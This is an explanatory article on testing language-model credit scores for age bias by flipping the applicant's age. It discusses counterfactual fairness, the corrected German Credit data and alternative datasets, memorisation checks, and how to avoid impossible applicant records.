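# Testing Language-Model Credit Scores for Age Bias by Changing the Applicant's Age

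## What the test asks, and why age is an unusual case

An age-flip test checks whether a language model that scores loan applications gives an applicant a different score when only the stated age changes. Suppose a 24-year-old applies for an unsecured loan of $10,000 over 36 months. She works full-time, has held her job for three years and earns $50,000 a year. She pays $500 a month on existing debts, has $5,000 in savings and a credit score of 680, and has made no late payments in the past five years. The model rates her application 78 on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer applicants. The tester then changes "24" to "50", leaves every other word alone and resubmits the application. The model now rates it 74.

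The two ages and the two scores are invented for illustration. The financial details come from a real test. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave them to 18 language models, describing the applicant as "young" or "old" instead of giving a specific age, and adding the applicant's race, sex, citizenship and education.

An *age flip* changes the age stated on an application and leaves every other entry the same. The original application and its altered copy, scored by the same model, form a *counterfactual pair*. Age is the *protected attribute* in this test, a personal characteristic, like race or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The *risk score* is the number the model gives an applicant.

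### How a language model scores an applicant

Credit scoring is much older than language models. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes it as a statistical technology for quantifying the risk a borrower poses. Lenders use the scores to decide on applications, help set the price of loans and manage existing accounts. They want to know the *probability of default*, the estimated chance that a borrower will fail to repay as agreed.

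"Fail to repay" can mean different things. In the Home Credit data, which *JevRisk* (2026) uses to test a language-model scoring system, it means paying one of the first instalments more than a set number of days late. In the credit-card records that Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) used in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, it means defaulting in the following month. A higher score also means a safer applicant in Chupilkin's test but a riskier one in *JevRisk*, where a labourer who scored 0.187 had payment difficulties and another applicant who scored 0.010 did not.

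A conventional scoring model applies weights learned from past borrowers to a row of numbers and categories. A language model reads text, so someone first has to turn the row into sentences (*serialization*). A row with the entries "duration 30, credit amount 5234, age 28" might become "a 28-year-old applicant asks for 5,234 Deutsche Marks over 30 months". The prompt then ends with a question or an instruction. Chupilkin asked for a number from 0 to 100. In *FINTRUST*, a set of trustworthiness tests for financial uses of language models, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked for a yes or no on whether the customer was likely to default. Pan and colleagues also asked for a yes or no, but they used the probability that the model assigned to each word to get a graded score.

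None of this requires the model to have seen a single loan record. Researchers call that use "zero-shot", and it works moderately well. The usual yardstick is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid; 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compared three small open models with LightGBM, a conventional method trained on the loan data. The language models reached between 0.61 and 0.67, and LightGBM reached 0.73. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, put a few worked examples into the prompt and got 0.72 on credit-card defaults, against 0.79 for a conventional model. Where loan records are scarce the order can reverse. On the Home Credit data *JevRisk* reports 0.628 for its zero-shot system, while the best of three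 conventional models with only 300 labelled loans to learn from managed 0.587. (The datasets differ, so these figures do not compare across papers.)

The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on examples from the task or the field. *LendNova* (2026) argues for fine-tuning because prompted models are often inconsistent and poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they state don't match how often the event happens. Fine-tuning doesn't have to involve loan outcomes, though. *Accept or Deny?* (2025), a study of loan approvals, includes two versions of FinMA among its ten models, and FinMA was fine-tuned for financial tasks more generally.

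Whether a model is zero-shot or fine-tuned affects where it could have learned a link between age and risk. A zero-shot model can only have learned it from general training, which includes what people have written about age and money. A model fine-tuned on repayment records may also have learned it from those records. Changing the applicant's age can reveal the link in either case, but it can't show where the model learned it.

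### Where the method comes from

The method of changing one characteristic and observing the decision was first used to study human decision-makers. British researchers were sending out fictitious job applications by 1970. Others hired actors, matched them in pairs and sent them to interviews. Critics objected that no two people match in everything an employer might notice, and that the actors knew what the study was about.

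Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided both problems by sending employers written résumés. They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, and randomly gave each one a distinctively White or distinctively African American name. Résumés with White names got one callback for about every 10 sent, compared with one for about every 15 with African American names. Because the assignment was random, the gap could only come from the names. An employer would have noticed the same résumé under two names, so the study compared averages over many employers rather than strict counterfactual pairs. A language model keeps no memory between separate requests, so a tester can observe its answers to both versions of the same applicant.

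Software engineers took up the idea in the following decade. In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) built a tool called Themis that generates inputs for a program, varies one characteristic and records whether the output changes. Their running example is a loan program with applicants under or over 40. They define the program as fair with respect to age if changing only an applicant's age never changes the answer, and they measure unfairness by the share of applicants whose answer changes.

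They contrast this with the more common approach of comparing approval rates between groups. If 30% of applicants under 40 get a loan and 40% of those over 40 do, the *group disparity* is 10 percentage points. That figure can miss bias, because a program might favour the older version of one applicant and the younger version of another, and the two would cancel in the totals. It can also suggest bias where there is none. If older applicants have higher incomes and larger savings, a program that doesn't use age will still approve more of them. Changing the applicant's age directly avoids both problems. The tester also doesn't need to know the right answer, such as whether the applicant in the opening example would have repaid, because the test compares two outputs of the same model.

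In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues applied the method to language models on a large scale. They wrote prompts for 70 kinds of decision, several about loans, mortgages and credit limits, and filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial or ethnic groups, for a total of 9,450 prompts. Hu and colleagues later applied the same kind of substitution to credit applicants, changing age, sex or race and checking whether the default prediction stayed the same.

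The word "counterfactual" comes from a separate line of work. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a prediction is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that individual belonged to a different group. In simplified notation, take an applicant whose protected attribute has the value a and whose other recorded features are x. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair to that applicant if, for every outcome y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take,

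$$\Pr[\hat{Y}(a') = y \mid x, a] = \Pr[\hat{Y}(a) = y \mid x, a]$$

Here Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the same applicant would get if the attribute were set to a′ in a causal model, a set of equations that describe how variables affect one another. Unobserved background factors that shape the applicant's record keep their values when the attribute changes. Under this definition, changing age also changes everything that age affects, such as years of employment, and everything else stays fixed. A plain flip changes only the age entry, even if other entries would have been different had the applicant really been older.

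Much of the language-model literature uses the same name for both. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024), for instance, describes counterfactual fairness as replacing identity terms in a prompt and checking whether the response stays the same. A paper that calls a model "counterfactually fair" may well mean only that the model passed a plain flip.

### What sets age apart

Most of this machinery grew up around race and sex, and age fits it awkwardly.

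Age is a number, so a test can change it in many ways, whereas credit datasets usually record sex as one of two values, which leaves only one swap. The nine ages in Tamkin and colleagues' prompts, from 20 to 100 in steps of ten, allow 36 pairs, and a model could treat 20 and 50 alike while marking down 80. Researchers often deal with this by splitting applicants into two age groups. Galhotra and colleagues split at 40, and *findr* (2026), which proposes a method for fairer credit scoring, splits at 25 in all eight of its public lending datasets. Any such split limits what a study can find. With a split at 25, for example, a penalty that begins at 65 is hidden in the average for everyone aged 26 or older. Tamkin and colleagues kept age as a number but summarized its effect with a single straight-line term, which cannot show that a model prefers the middle-aged to both the young and the old.

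Age also differs from race because people grow older, so a rule that lowers the scores of applicants in their twenties affects each generation in turn rather than the same people for life. This arguably makes unequal treatment by age less serious, since the burden could even out over a lifetime, but only if the rule stays in place. An applicant who could not borrow at 24 gets no offsetting advantage at 50 if the lender has since changed its model.

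Because people accumulate things as they age, the same entry means something different at different ages. Savings of $5,000 are decent for a 24-year-old but low for a 50-year-old. Suppose the model in the opening example took off four points only because the change in age affected how it scored the savings. It is not obvious whether this counts as bias against older applicants, and the flip alone cannot distinguish it from a flat penalty for being 50.

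The same difficulty is greater with work and credit histories, because an applicant's age limits how long they can be. Economists Neumark, Burn and Button (2019), in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, a study with more than 40,000 job applications, point out that earlier hiring experiments gave older and younger applicants similar experience to make them comparable, and that this may bias the results. An employer could reasonably wonder what a 50-year-old with three years of experience did before that, and react to the gap rather than the age. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) gives a similar example for race, in which changing an applicant's race but keeping the zip code can produce a combination that rarely or never occurs in the real population. With age, the combination can even be impossible, such as a 24-year-old who has spent 20 years in the same job.

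Age is closely tied to other entries in credit records. The Federal Reserve Board matched the credit files of 301,536 people to demographic data and built its own scoring model. It then re-estimated the model on people of a single race, and again on people of a single age group, to see whether any entry had been standing in for race or age. The scores barely changed when the Board removed the influence of race, but they did change when it removed that of age. The Board traced this change to the length of a person's credit history, which was partly a *proxy* for age, meaning that it carried information about age without stating it. Perhaps surprisingly, its role as a proxy had raised the scores of younger people somewhat and lowered those of older people slightly. Dropping the entry was not an easy remedy, because the length of the history also predicted repayment in its own right.

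Age also has some relation to repayment. The Board found that people under 30 had lower credit scores on average and that younger borrowers tended to repay less well than the rest of the population. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (2025) reports a slightly higher probability of default among borrowers in their early 20s in another dataset. These averages do not show that youth itself causes default, but a model's score could change with age simply because the model predicts well. The law reflects some of this. American credit-scoring models must exclude race and sex altogether, while the Board describes the exclusion of age as applying only "to a limited extent".

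### From a changed score to discrimination

The opening pair, 78 at age 24 and 74 at age 50, therefore leaves three questions open, and it helps to keep them apart.

The test checks whether changing the applicant's age changes the score. A language model can return different scores for identical text, so with a single rating at each age, a four-point gap might only reflect this variation. This is one reason to collect more than one rating, and Chupilkin collected ten ratings of every profile from every model.

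Even if a score gap persists when the test is repeated, it shows only that the edit had an effect, not that age caused it. Some models may change their scores after any small change to the text. Others may give a different score because the applicant's details no longer fit together, or because the savings look small for a 50-year-old.

Galhotra and colleagues use "discrimination" for any case where changing the characteristic changes the output, and they add that discrimination in this sense is not necessarily bad. A court or regulator means something narrower and would need information beyond the two scores, such as how the lender uses the score and whether the difference matches how people actually repay. In the invented pair, the older applicant scores four points lower, but the Federal Reserve Board found that younger borrowers repaid worse. A lender would therefore have trouble defending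 the difference as good prediction. It could at least have argued this if the younger applicant had scored lower.

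## Choosing the applicant records: the German Credit data and the alternatives

A tester can run an age flip on any application that states an age, even without a record of whether the applicant repaid. But if the model gives 24-year-olds lower scores, the tester needs repayment records to judge whether the difference is justified. Only records of how borrowers of different ages repaid can show whether the younger ones were riskier, and by how much. Some datasets lack this information, so the choice of dataset limits what the tester can conclude.

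### The German Credit data

Many credit-scoring studies rely on the German Credit data, as Szepannek and Lübke (2021) point out in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*. The dataset holds only 1,000 loans, each with 20 entries about the borrower and the loan, and a label of "good" or "bad". Hans Hofmann of the University of Hamburg published it in 1994 as *Statlog (German Credit Data)* in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets. He included a list explaining the codes used in the entries but did not say where the loans came from.

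The statistician Ulrike Grömping provided that account 25 years later, after tracing the file through older German-language sources. Her corrected version is in the UCI Machine Learning Repository as *South German Credit* (2019). The loans date from 1973 to 1975 and came from a regional bank in southern Germany, which *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists as Hypo Bank. A loan is labelled "good" if the borrower kept to the credit contract and "bad" otherwise. The literature usually calls the people in the file applicants, but it includes only people to whom the bank lent money.

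Nor did three in ten of the bank's loans go bad. Whoever drew the sample deliberately took far more of the bad loans than their share, and Szepannek and Lübke put the original figure at around 5%. Compared with the good loans, the bad ones are over-represented about eightfold:

$$\frac{0.30/0.70}{0.05/0.95}\approx 8.1$$

Every default rate that a tester computes directly from the file is therefore much too high.

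Before the correction, people guessed at the file's origin, and some of those guesses have persisted. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) dates the bank's data to 1994, but that is the year of publication. Fairness Measures' *Datasets and Software for Detecting Algorithmic Discrimination*, an online catalogue, attributes the file to the credit agency SCHUFA. The date matters for a language model because a prompt built from these records describes someone who borrows in Deutsche Marks and whose record notes whether they have a landline.

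### One record, and what is wrong with it

Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, hosts a copy of the file, *german credit from r*, that gives the entries in words. The first record, labelled "good", describes a 67-year-old who borrows 1,169 Deutsche Marks over six months for a radio or television. The borrower's current account is overdrawn, the credit history is listed as "critical account", and savings are unknown or nil. The borrower is a skilled worker who has held the same job for at least seven years, owns a home, has a telephone and is a foreign worker.

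Much of this description is unreliable. According to Szepannek and Lübke, Grömping corrected 11 of the 20 entries. The published lists paired words with the wrong codes for account status, credit history, savings, property and housing, so the overdrawn account and the "critical" history may both be wrong. The list for foreign workers swapped "yes" and "no", so it wrongly described our 67-year-old as a foreign worker and put the share of foreign workers among the borrowers at 96.3% instead of 3.7%.

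Other entries look like quantities but are codes for bands. A "4" for years at the present address, for example, doesn't mean four years. The instalment rate, the number of credits at the bank and the number of dependants are coded the same way. Somebody also transformed the real loan amounts in a way that kept their order, and no one now knows how.

Most of these errors matter little to a conventional scoring model, because it learns from the codes, and a code that goes with default still does so under the wrong name. A language model reads the names, so if the tester gives it the old wording, it scores a description that doesn't match the real borrower. Changing the age would still give a fair comparison in one sense, since both copies of the record carry the same errors, but the model might treat age differently in a person with a troubled history than in one with a clean record. The corrected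 file is just as easy to download, so there is no good reason to use the old one. The tester should also write banded values as ranges.

Even with corrected labels, the data can't show every applicant's sex, because the bank's records combined sex with marital status and gave single men the same code as women who are or have been married. *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019), which appeared the month before the corrected file, mistakenly states that sex can be derived from this column. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) repeats the mistake by reporting 690 men and 310 women, although the corrected file was available by then. The file also has no entry for race, so a tester who wants to compare an age flip with a race flip has to add one.

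These mistakes affect findings. *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (2022) reports that 69% of the foreign workers in the file have good credit, that 84% would if they were citizens with the same characteristics, and that there may be some discrimination. But the paper gives the other group a rate of 89%, and the rate for the whole file is 70%, so the 69% group must be the larger one. Most people in the file were not foreign workers, so the real foreign workers are the group with the 89% rate. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) still described German Credit as a reliable benchmark for comparing methods of reducing bias.

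The errors did not affect age, which is recorded in years and was not among the corrected entries. KEEL, another dataset archive, gives a range of 19 to 75 with no missing values.

### How default varies with age in the file

Fairness studies usually split the borrowers in the German Credit data into two groups at age 25, a convention that researchers generally trace to a 2009 paper by Kamiran and Calders. The data include 190 borrowers aged 25 or under and 810 older ones, according to the 2021 survey.

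A different grouping appears in *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* by Kingsman (2021), which compares people aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older. The printed table has two problems. Its headings give 700 bad risks and 300 good ones, the reverse of the documented totals. It also puts only 194 people between 25 and 60, which leaves 806 outside that range. Only 190 borrowers are 25 or under, so more than 600 of the 806 would have to be over 60. That cannot be right for a file in which, according to *Accept or Deny?*, most borrowers are in their twenties. Kingsman's table for a separate bank-marketing dataset has the same oddity, with just 1,978 of 41,188 clients between 25 and 60. Almost certainly both sets of headings are reversed. With the headings put right, the counts are these:

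| Age group as printed | Probable age group | Good | Bad | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 60 | Under 25 or over 60 | 123 | 71 | 36.6% |
| Under 25 or over 60 | 25 to 60 | 577 | 229 | 28.4% |

The two mistakes happen to cancel. Kingsman concludes that people aged 25 to 60 do better, and they do. In the paper's table for sex, only the good and bad headings are reversed, so nothing cancels and the conclusion comes out backwards. Kingsman has women doing better, whereas the counts show 72% good loans among records coded male and 65% among those coded female. *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* gives the same two percentages to the opposite sexes, which suggests that its labels are swapped too. (Neither paper can really know, given the merged column.)

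The corrected table shows a gap of about eight percentage points between the age groups. Because the smaller group has only 194 people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 points. The gap also shrinks once the oversampling of bad loans is undone. If the sampling ignored age, dividing each group's odds of default by 8.1 gives default rates of roughly 6.6% and 4.6%, a gap of two points. Comparing a language model's stated probabilities of default with this file requires the same adjustment, because otherwise realistic probabilities will look far too low.

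Kingsman's grouping lumps the youngest borrowers with the oldest, a drawback that *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* avoids by using three age bands. It used a random forest, a conventional method that averages many decision trees, to estimate how often people in each band would receive a good rating. The figures were 68% for ages 19 to 37, 75% for 38 to 56 and 72% for 57 to 75. Moving the youngest band into the middle one, while keeping their other characteristics the same, raised their estimated rate to 75%. This is close to an age flip on a conventional model, and suggests that the other entries do not explain the lower ratings of the young. The rate was also highest in the middle band, a pattern that a single cut at 25 cannot show.

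German Credit has few borrowers over 60. Kingsman counts 194 people under 25 or over 60, and the survey counts 190 people aged 25 or under, so there are only four more borrowers over 60 than borrowers aged exactly 25. The over-60 group can hardly be more than a few dozen people. In a sample of 40 with a true bad share of 30%, the observed share could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. So if a model marks down a 68-year-old, German Credit can't show whether borrowers of that age repaid worse.

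### The alternatives

Larger and newer collections exist. The table compares those that studies of language models have used, or could use, for an age flip.

| Records | Size | Country | Period | Age entry | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, corrected | 1,000 | West Germany | 1973–75 | Years | Kept to the contract or not |
| Taiwan credit-card defaults | 30,000 | Taiwan | 2005 | Years | Default in the following month |
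| Home Credit | 307,511 with labels | Not disclosed | Released 2018 | Days before the application | Late on an early instalment |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 with labels | Not disclosed | Released 2011 | Years | At least 90 days late within two years |
| Ghana loan data | Probably 1,451 | Ghana | Published 2018 | Years | Loan granted or refused |
| Invented profiles | Any | Any | Any | Whatever the tester writes | None |

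The Taiwan data, Home Credit and Give Me Some Credit record what borrowers did, and they are large enough for much narrower age bands than German Credit allows. A tester can therefore flip the age and also check whether the score moves with age in the same direction as actual repayment. The Taiwan file covers people who already had a credit card, and its label records default in the next month, which is different from default on a three-year loan. Pan and colleagues flipped sex in 5,000 of its records, and the same procedure would work for age. Home Credit contains actual loan applications, which are closer to what a lender would give the model, but its label records trouble with early instalments, and a borrower who has such trouble may still repay the loan. The Give Me Some Credit label covers the following two years, but the file has only ten entries per borrower, so an application written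 from them would have little detail.

*Accept or Deny?* reports 614 records and 13 features for its Ghana dataset, and 1,451 records and 18 features for its American dataset, but the American feature list has 13 entries, so the two rows look swapped. A more serious problem is that the Ghana label records whether the bank granted the loan, while the study asked the models how likely the person was to repay. A model that scores well on this label agrees with the bank staff's decisions, including any tendency to be harder on younger or older people. Such a tendency is plausible, since the data come from a study of sex discrimination in Ghanaian bank lending. One entry is the ratio of the amount granted to the amount requested, which nearly reveals the decision, so a tester should remove it. Changing the age in these records can show whether a model responds to age, but the label is not evidence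 about default. The American dataset in the same study has no age entry.

Newer alternatives to the German Credit data include a dataset of Romanian consumer loans, which Moldovan (2022) released in *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* because public records of real lending are scarce.

Invented profiles, like those written by Chupilkin and by Tamkin and colleagues, give the tester the most control. The tester can include every age equally often, even ages that hardly occur in the German file, and choose the other details to suit the question. But nobody ever lent money to these people, so if the score falls when a profile ages from 50 to 70, there are no repayment records to show whether the fall is too large, too small or about right. The result also holds only for the kind of person the tester thought to invent. It would be sensible to use invented profiles to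 find out how the model responds across the whole range of ages, and a large repayment dataset to find out how default varies with age. A lender that tests its own system has a better source than either in its past applications, provided it kept the ages and the outcomes.

### Whether the model has already seen the records

Another weakness of public datasets is that a language model may have already been trained on the test records, including their labels. Language models learn from text gathered from the internet, where German Credit has been available since 1994.

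Memorisation is known to inflate a model's measured accuracy, and it could also distort an age flip. Suppose a model has memorised the 67-year-old's record with the label "good", and scores the original as safe partly for that reason. When the tester changes 67 to 30, the record no longer matches the memorised one, and the score gets worse. The change would look like a penalty for youth, even though it came from breaking the match. A memorised bad loan would instead be scored as safer after the edit, whether the age was raised or lowered.

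Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, developed four tests for this kind of memory and released them as a software package called tabmemcheck. They rely on the fact that a dataset is usually stored as a text file with its rows in a fixed order:

- The header test shows the model the first few rows and asks for the next ones, word for word.
- The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file.
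- The feature completion test hides one highly distinctive value in a row and asks the model to fill it in. In German Credit the loan amount would be a natural choice.
- The first token test asks only for the beginning of the next row, and compares the model's success with always guessing the most common beginning.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed the header test on all six popular datasets that had been public before 2021, and GPT-4 could reproduce two of them in full. But on Adult, a widely used dataset of American incomes, both models could reproduce the opening rows but not random ones. Memory also affected performance, since slight changes to the numbers and format lowered accuracy by an average of six percentage points on the memorised datasets and made no difference on unfamiliar ones. Bordt and colleagues did not test German Credit, but their method is easy to apply to other datasets. *Limited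 Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) used the package to show that GPT-4o could reproduce column names and rows from a public heart-disease dataset.

A model that fails to recite a dataset may still have learned a good deal about it. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) replaced recitation with multiple-choice questions. One type hides a fifth of the entries in a row and offers five ways to fill them in. Another shows five complete rows, only one of which is real. The researchers then checked whether the model beat several forms of guessing. On Adult, six models recited no rows in the older tests, but the new questions revealed signs of exposure in every model listed in the final results. On the Taiwan credit-card data, five of six models showed such signs, and the signs were generally stronger in larger models.

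For German Credit, the first type of question would hide four of the 20 entries. Guessing would get about 40 of 200 questions right, and on a simple binomial test, around 55 correct answers would be unlikely to be due to chance. But a model that has never seen the file can still beat random guessing by choosing common values or values that go together. Silvestri and colleagues therefore also compare the model with guesses based on how often each value occurs, and beating those is stronger evidence that the model has seen the file. They stress that a poor result on their method can never rule out exposure, and Bordt and colleagues make a similar point about their own tests.

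Searching the training data for copies can also miss some, even for the few models whose training data are public. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) reports that the training data of Tabula-8B, a language model trained specially on tables, contained test records that standard checks for duplicates had missed. The same records can appear under different column names, for example. Such checks could also miss German Credit, because it circulates in the original codes, in an all-number version, in words and now in a corrected edition.

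It is safer to assume that a current model has seen German Credit. The tester can change a few unimportant digits in both copies of a record, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that neither matches the public file and the two still differ only in age. This makes recall less likely, but a near match might still trigger it, so it also helps to look at good and bad loans separately. If changing the age pushes good loans towards riskier scores and bad loans towards safer ones, memory is a more likely explanation than age. Invented profiles avoid the problem almost entirely. Records behind a registration page may also be safer, since Bordt and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised rows from a credit dataset that the scoring company FICO releases only to registered users.

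## Changing the age without creating an impossible applicant

### Which ages to compare

Comparing two ages or two age groups requires only one altered copy of each record, but it can miss an age penalty. In an invented example, a model gives the same applicant a score of 70 at age 20, 78 at age 45 and 71 at age 70, with higher scores for safer applicants. Changing the age from 20 to 70 raises the score by only one point, which looks like equal treatment, even though the model scores the applicant seven or eight points lower at those ages than at 45.

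Splitting applicants into two age groups also doesn't determine which ages to test. With the usual split at 25, changing an applicant's age from 24 to 26 or from 20 to 60 moves them into the older group, but the second change is much larger. The tester should pick and state a typical age for each group.

Another option is to change every applicant's age by a fixed amount, such as adding ten years. This keeps each altered applicant fairly close to the original, and grouping the results by starting age shows whether ten more years help a 25-year-old and hurt a 60-year-old. But small age changes tend to produce small changes in the score, which are harder to tell from noise.

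A sweep gives each applicant a series of ages. Going from 20 to 75 in steps of five makes 12 versions of each record and covers almost the full range in the German Credit data. Sweeping 200 records takes 2,400 requests, not many more than the 2,000 needed for a single flip of 1,000 records. The sweep can reveal the curve in the example above, but it tests a smaller variety of applicants. For a first look at a model, the sweep seems the better choice.

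### How to word the age

A number is the most precise way to state an age. With a birth date, the model has to calculate the age and needs the application date to do so. For example, a German Credit borrower who was 45 in 1974 was born in 1929. Without the application date, a model could easily calculate that person's age as about 97.

The words "young" and "old", which Chupilkin used without defining them, are less likely than an exact age to contradict the rest of the application. The applicant in those prompts has made no late payments in five years, which would be odd for an 18-year-old but fits a "young" person of 28. But without definitions, we can't tell which ages the result compares. Two models may also give different results only because one treats "old" as 55 and the other as 80.

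Wording can matter more than age itself. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, trained a language model to estimate how likely an advertisement is to be relevant to a search query. For an ad recruiting engineers, the estimate was 0.373 when the query mentioned "young adults" and 0.893 when it mentioned "people aged 22 to 35". For "middle-aged/older adults" it was 0.106. Two phrases for much the same people therefore differed by 0.52, about twice the gap between young and older adults. (The researchers shifted the published values by undisclosed constants, so the differences mean more than the levels.)

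The task was ad relevance, not lending, and each figure is a single prediction. Scores for loan ads in the same study were much steadier across the two phrases, at 0.943 and 0.946 when the ad offered up to $100,000, and 0.904 and 0.929 when it offered small loans. Credit scores may be just as steady, which is easy to check by stating the same age in several ways, such as "aged 24" and "24 years old". If rewording the age moves the score as much as changing it from 24 to 50, the age result is little evidence of age bias.

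The rest of the text also has to stay the same, which is hard to guarantee when a language model writes the applications. Tamkin and colleagues had one fill in their templates. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) later sorted the resulting prompts into 1,050 groups of nine, where the prompts in each group should have differed only in age. After they removed the ages, all nine prompts were identical in just 16 groups. In one scenario, 60-year-old military recruits are "young", "older" or "elderly", depending on their race and gender. Part of any age effect in those prompts could therefore come from other words.

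Pan and colleagues avoid this by using ordinary code. They store each person as a set of fields, change one field and produce the text again from the same template. Changing the age in their credit template would alter only the number and sometimes the article before it, from "a" to "an".

### One record at 45 and at 20

An edit that changes only the age can still produce an applicant who could not exist. The borrower below is invented, but the entries use the categories of the corrected German Credit file.

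| Entry | Original, aged 45 | The same entry at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in present job | At least 7 years | Impossible, since the job would have begun by age 13 |
| Occupation | Skilled employee | Possible, but not after seven years in the job |
| Time at present address | At least 7 years | Possible, probably in the parents' home |
| Housing | Owner | Rare, and at odds with living in the parents' home |
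| Credit history | Repaid all credits at this bank | Possible, but with little time to have done it |
| Dependants | 3 or more | Very unlikely |
| Loan | 3,000 Deutsche Marks over 24 months, for furniture | Ordinary |

Suppose the score falls from 78 to 66 after this flip. The model may be penalising youth, or it may be responding to an application that cannot be true. A loan officer would also mark down such an application, because a false employment record can be a sign of fraud. The contradiction could also raise the score. A 20-year-old homeowner with seven years of steady work would be an exceptional applicant, and if the model raises the score for this, the increase might hide a penalty for being 20.

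To check whether contradictions affect the score, the tester could create one without changing the age. For example, the tester could keep the borrower at 45 but change the time in the job to 38 years, so that the job began at age seven. A longer time in a job normally counts in an applicant's favour, so if the score drops, the contradiction is probably the cause. Contradictions may then also explain some of the shift seen when the age was changed.

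Raising an applicant's age can also create unusual applications. The longest loans in the file run for 72 months, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, so a borrower whose age is changed to 75 might finish repaying at 81. A lower score for that borrower would be easy to understand, but we could infer little from it about how the model treats 75-year-olds who ask for shorter loans.

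Screening the wording can miss impossible applicants. Tamkin and colleagues removed templates about children and students to avoid phrases like "a 90-year-old child", and human raters gave a sample of their prompts an average quality score of 4.76 out of 5. Yet Christian and Mazor found prompts describing a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher who had been an insurance customer "for many years", and people with "100 years of experience". They also point out that the raters saw only 29 of the 70 scenarios. Christian and Mazor could not separate legitimate from illegitimate reasons for treating ages differently in these prompts, and dropped age from their own experiments.

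### Direct and total effects

Whether to change other entries along with the age depends on what the tester wants to measure. The *direct effect* of age is the change in the score when only the age changes. The *total effect* also includes changes in the score due to the consequences of age, such as a younger applicant's shorter time in the job and fewer past loans. *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains the distinction with graduate admissions at Berkeley. Changing an applicant's gender but keeping the same department gives the direct effect. Letting the department change as well adds the *indirect effect* of gender through the choice of department.

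In symbols, let S(a, x) be the score of an applicant of age a whose other entries are x, and let x(a′) be the entries that the applicant would have had at age a′. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = S(a', x) - S(a, x)$$

$$\text{total effect} = S(a', x(a')) - S(a, x)$$

Suppose our borrower scores 78 at age 45, 72 when we change only the age to 20, and 60 when we also give the 20-year-old one year in the job, a rented room and no earlier loans. The direct effect of age is −6 points and the total effect is −18. The other 12 points of the drop come from the entries we changed to fit the new age.

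Changing only the stated age measures the direct effect of age on the score. This requires no theory of how people's lives change with age, because the tester controls everything the model reads. The total effect also includes the usual consequences of being young, so measuring how much worse a younger applicant does overall requires such a theory. If the aim is to find out whether a model uses the stated age, the direct effect is the one to measure.

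The total effect of age is ambiguous because there is more than one way to define a younger version of an applicant. The 20-year-old version of someone who was 45 in 1974 could be the same person in 1949 or a person born in 1954, and those two would have had very different jobs and savings. Using the person born in 1954 makes more sense for a lender choosing among current applicants, but the tester has to specify that choice.

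There are three ways to deal with impossible applicants, and they don't all measure the same effect.

### Keeping to plausible ages

The simplest remedy is to allow only ages that fit the record. If nobody starts a job before 15, a borrower with at least seven years in the job can be 22 but not 20. The tester applies a rule like this to every record and discards the age changes that break it. The remaining changes still measure the direct effect, but only for the applicants and ages that pass.

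This rule excludes many of the most interesting comparisons. Testers can try every age from 20 to 75 only on applicants with short work histories. Such histories are not typical of older applicants, so the model may react to the short history rather than the age. The rule also requires judgement. A 22-year-old who has done the same job since 15 could exist, but a tester might reasonably exclude such a rare case.

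The tester could instead leave the time in the job out of both copies. This removes the contradiction, but a lender would normally provide that detail, and the model might treat age differently when it has less information. With invented profiles, it is easier to choose details that suit a wide range of ages. Chupilkin's applicant, for example, could be any age from about 23 upwards.

### Changing the entries that depend on age

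A tester who wants the total effect also has to change the entries that depend on age. This requires a causal model of which entries age affects and by how much. The usual procedure is to work out what is particular to the applicant, change the age, and then recalculate the entries that depend on it.

Suppose 45-year-olds have spent an average of nine years in their present job and 20-year-olds one year. A 45-year-old with 12 years is three above the average, so the 20-year-old version gets four years, which is just about possible. But a 45-year-old with 16 years becomes a 20-year-old with eight, which is another impossible applicant, and one with five years becomes a 20-year-old with minus three. It would be safer to keep the applicant's rank. A 45-year-old who has been in their job longer than 80% of 45-year-olds would become a 20-year-old who has been in theirs longer than 80% of 20-year-olds.

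Szepannek and Lübke used the same kind of subtraction to build a fairer scorecard from the corrected German Credit data. A scorecard is a conventional scoring model that adds up points for each entry. Because the file does not reliably show sex, they simulated a gender for each borrower and linked it to the status of the borrower's current account, with women getting the safer statuses. They then predicted account status from gender, subtracted the prediction from the actual status and gave the scorecard only the difference (the *residual*).

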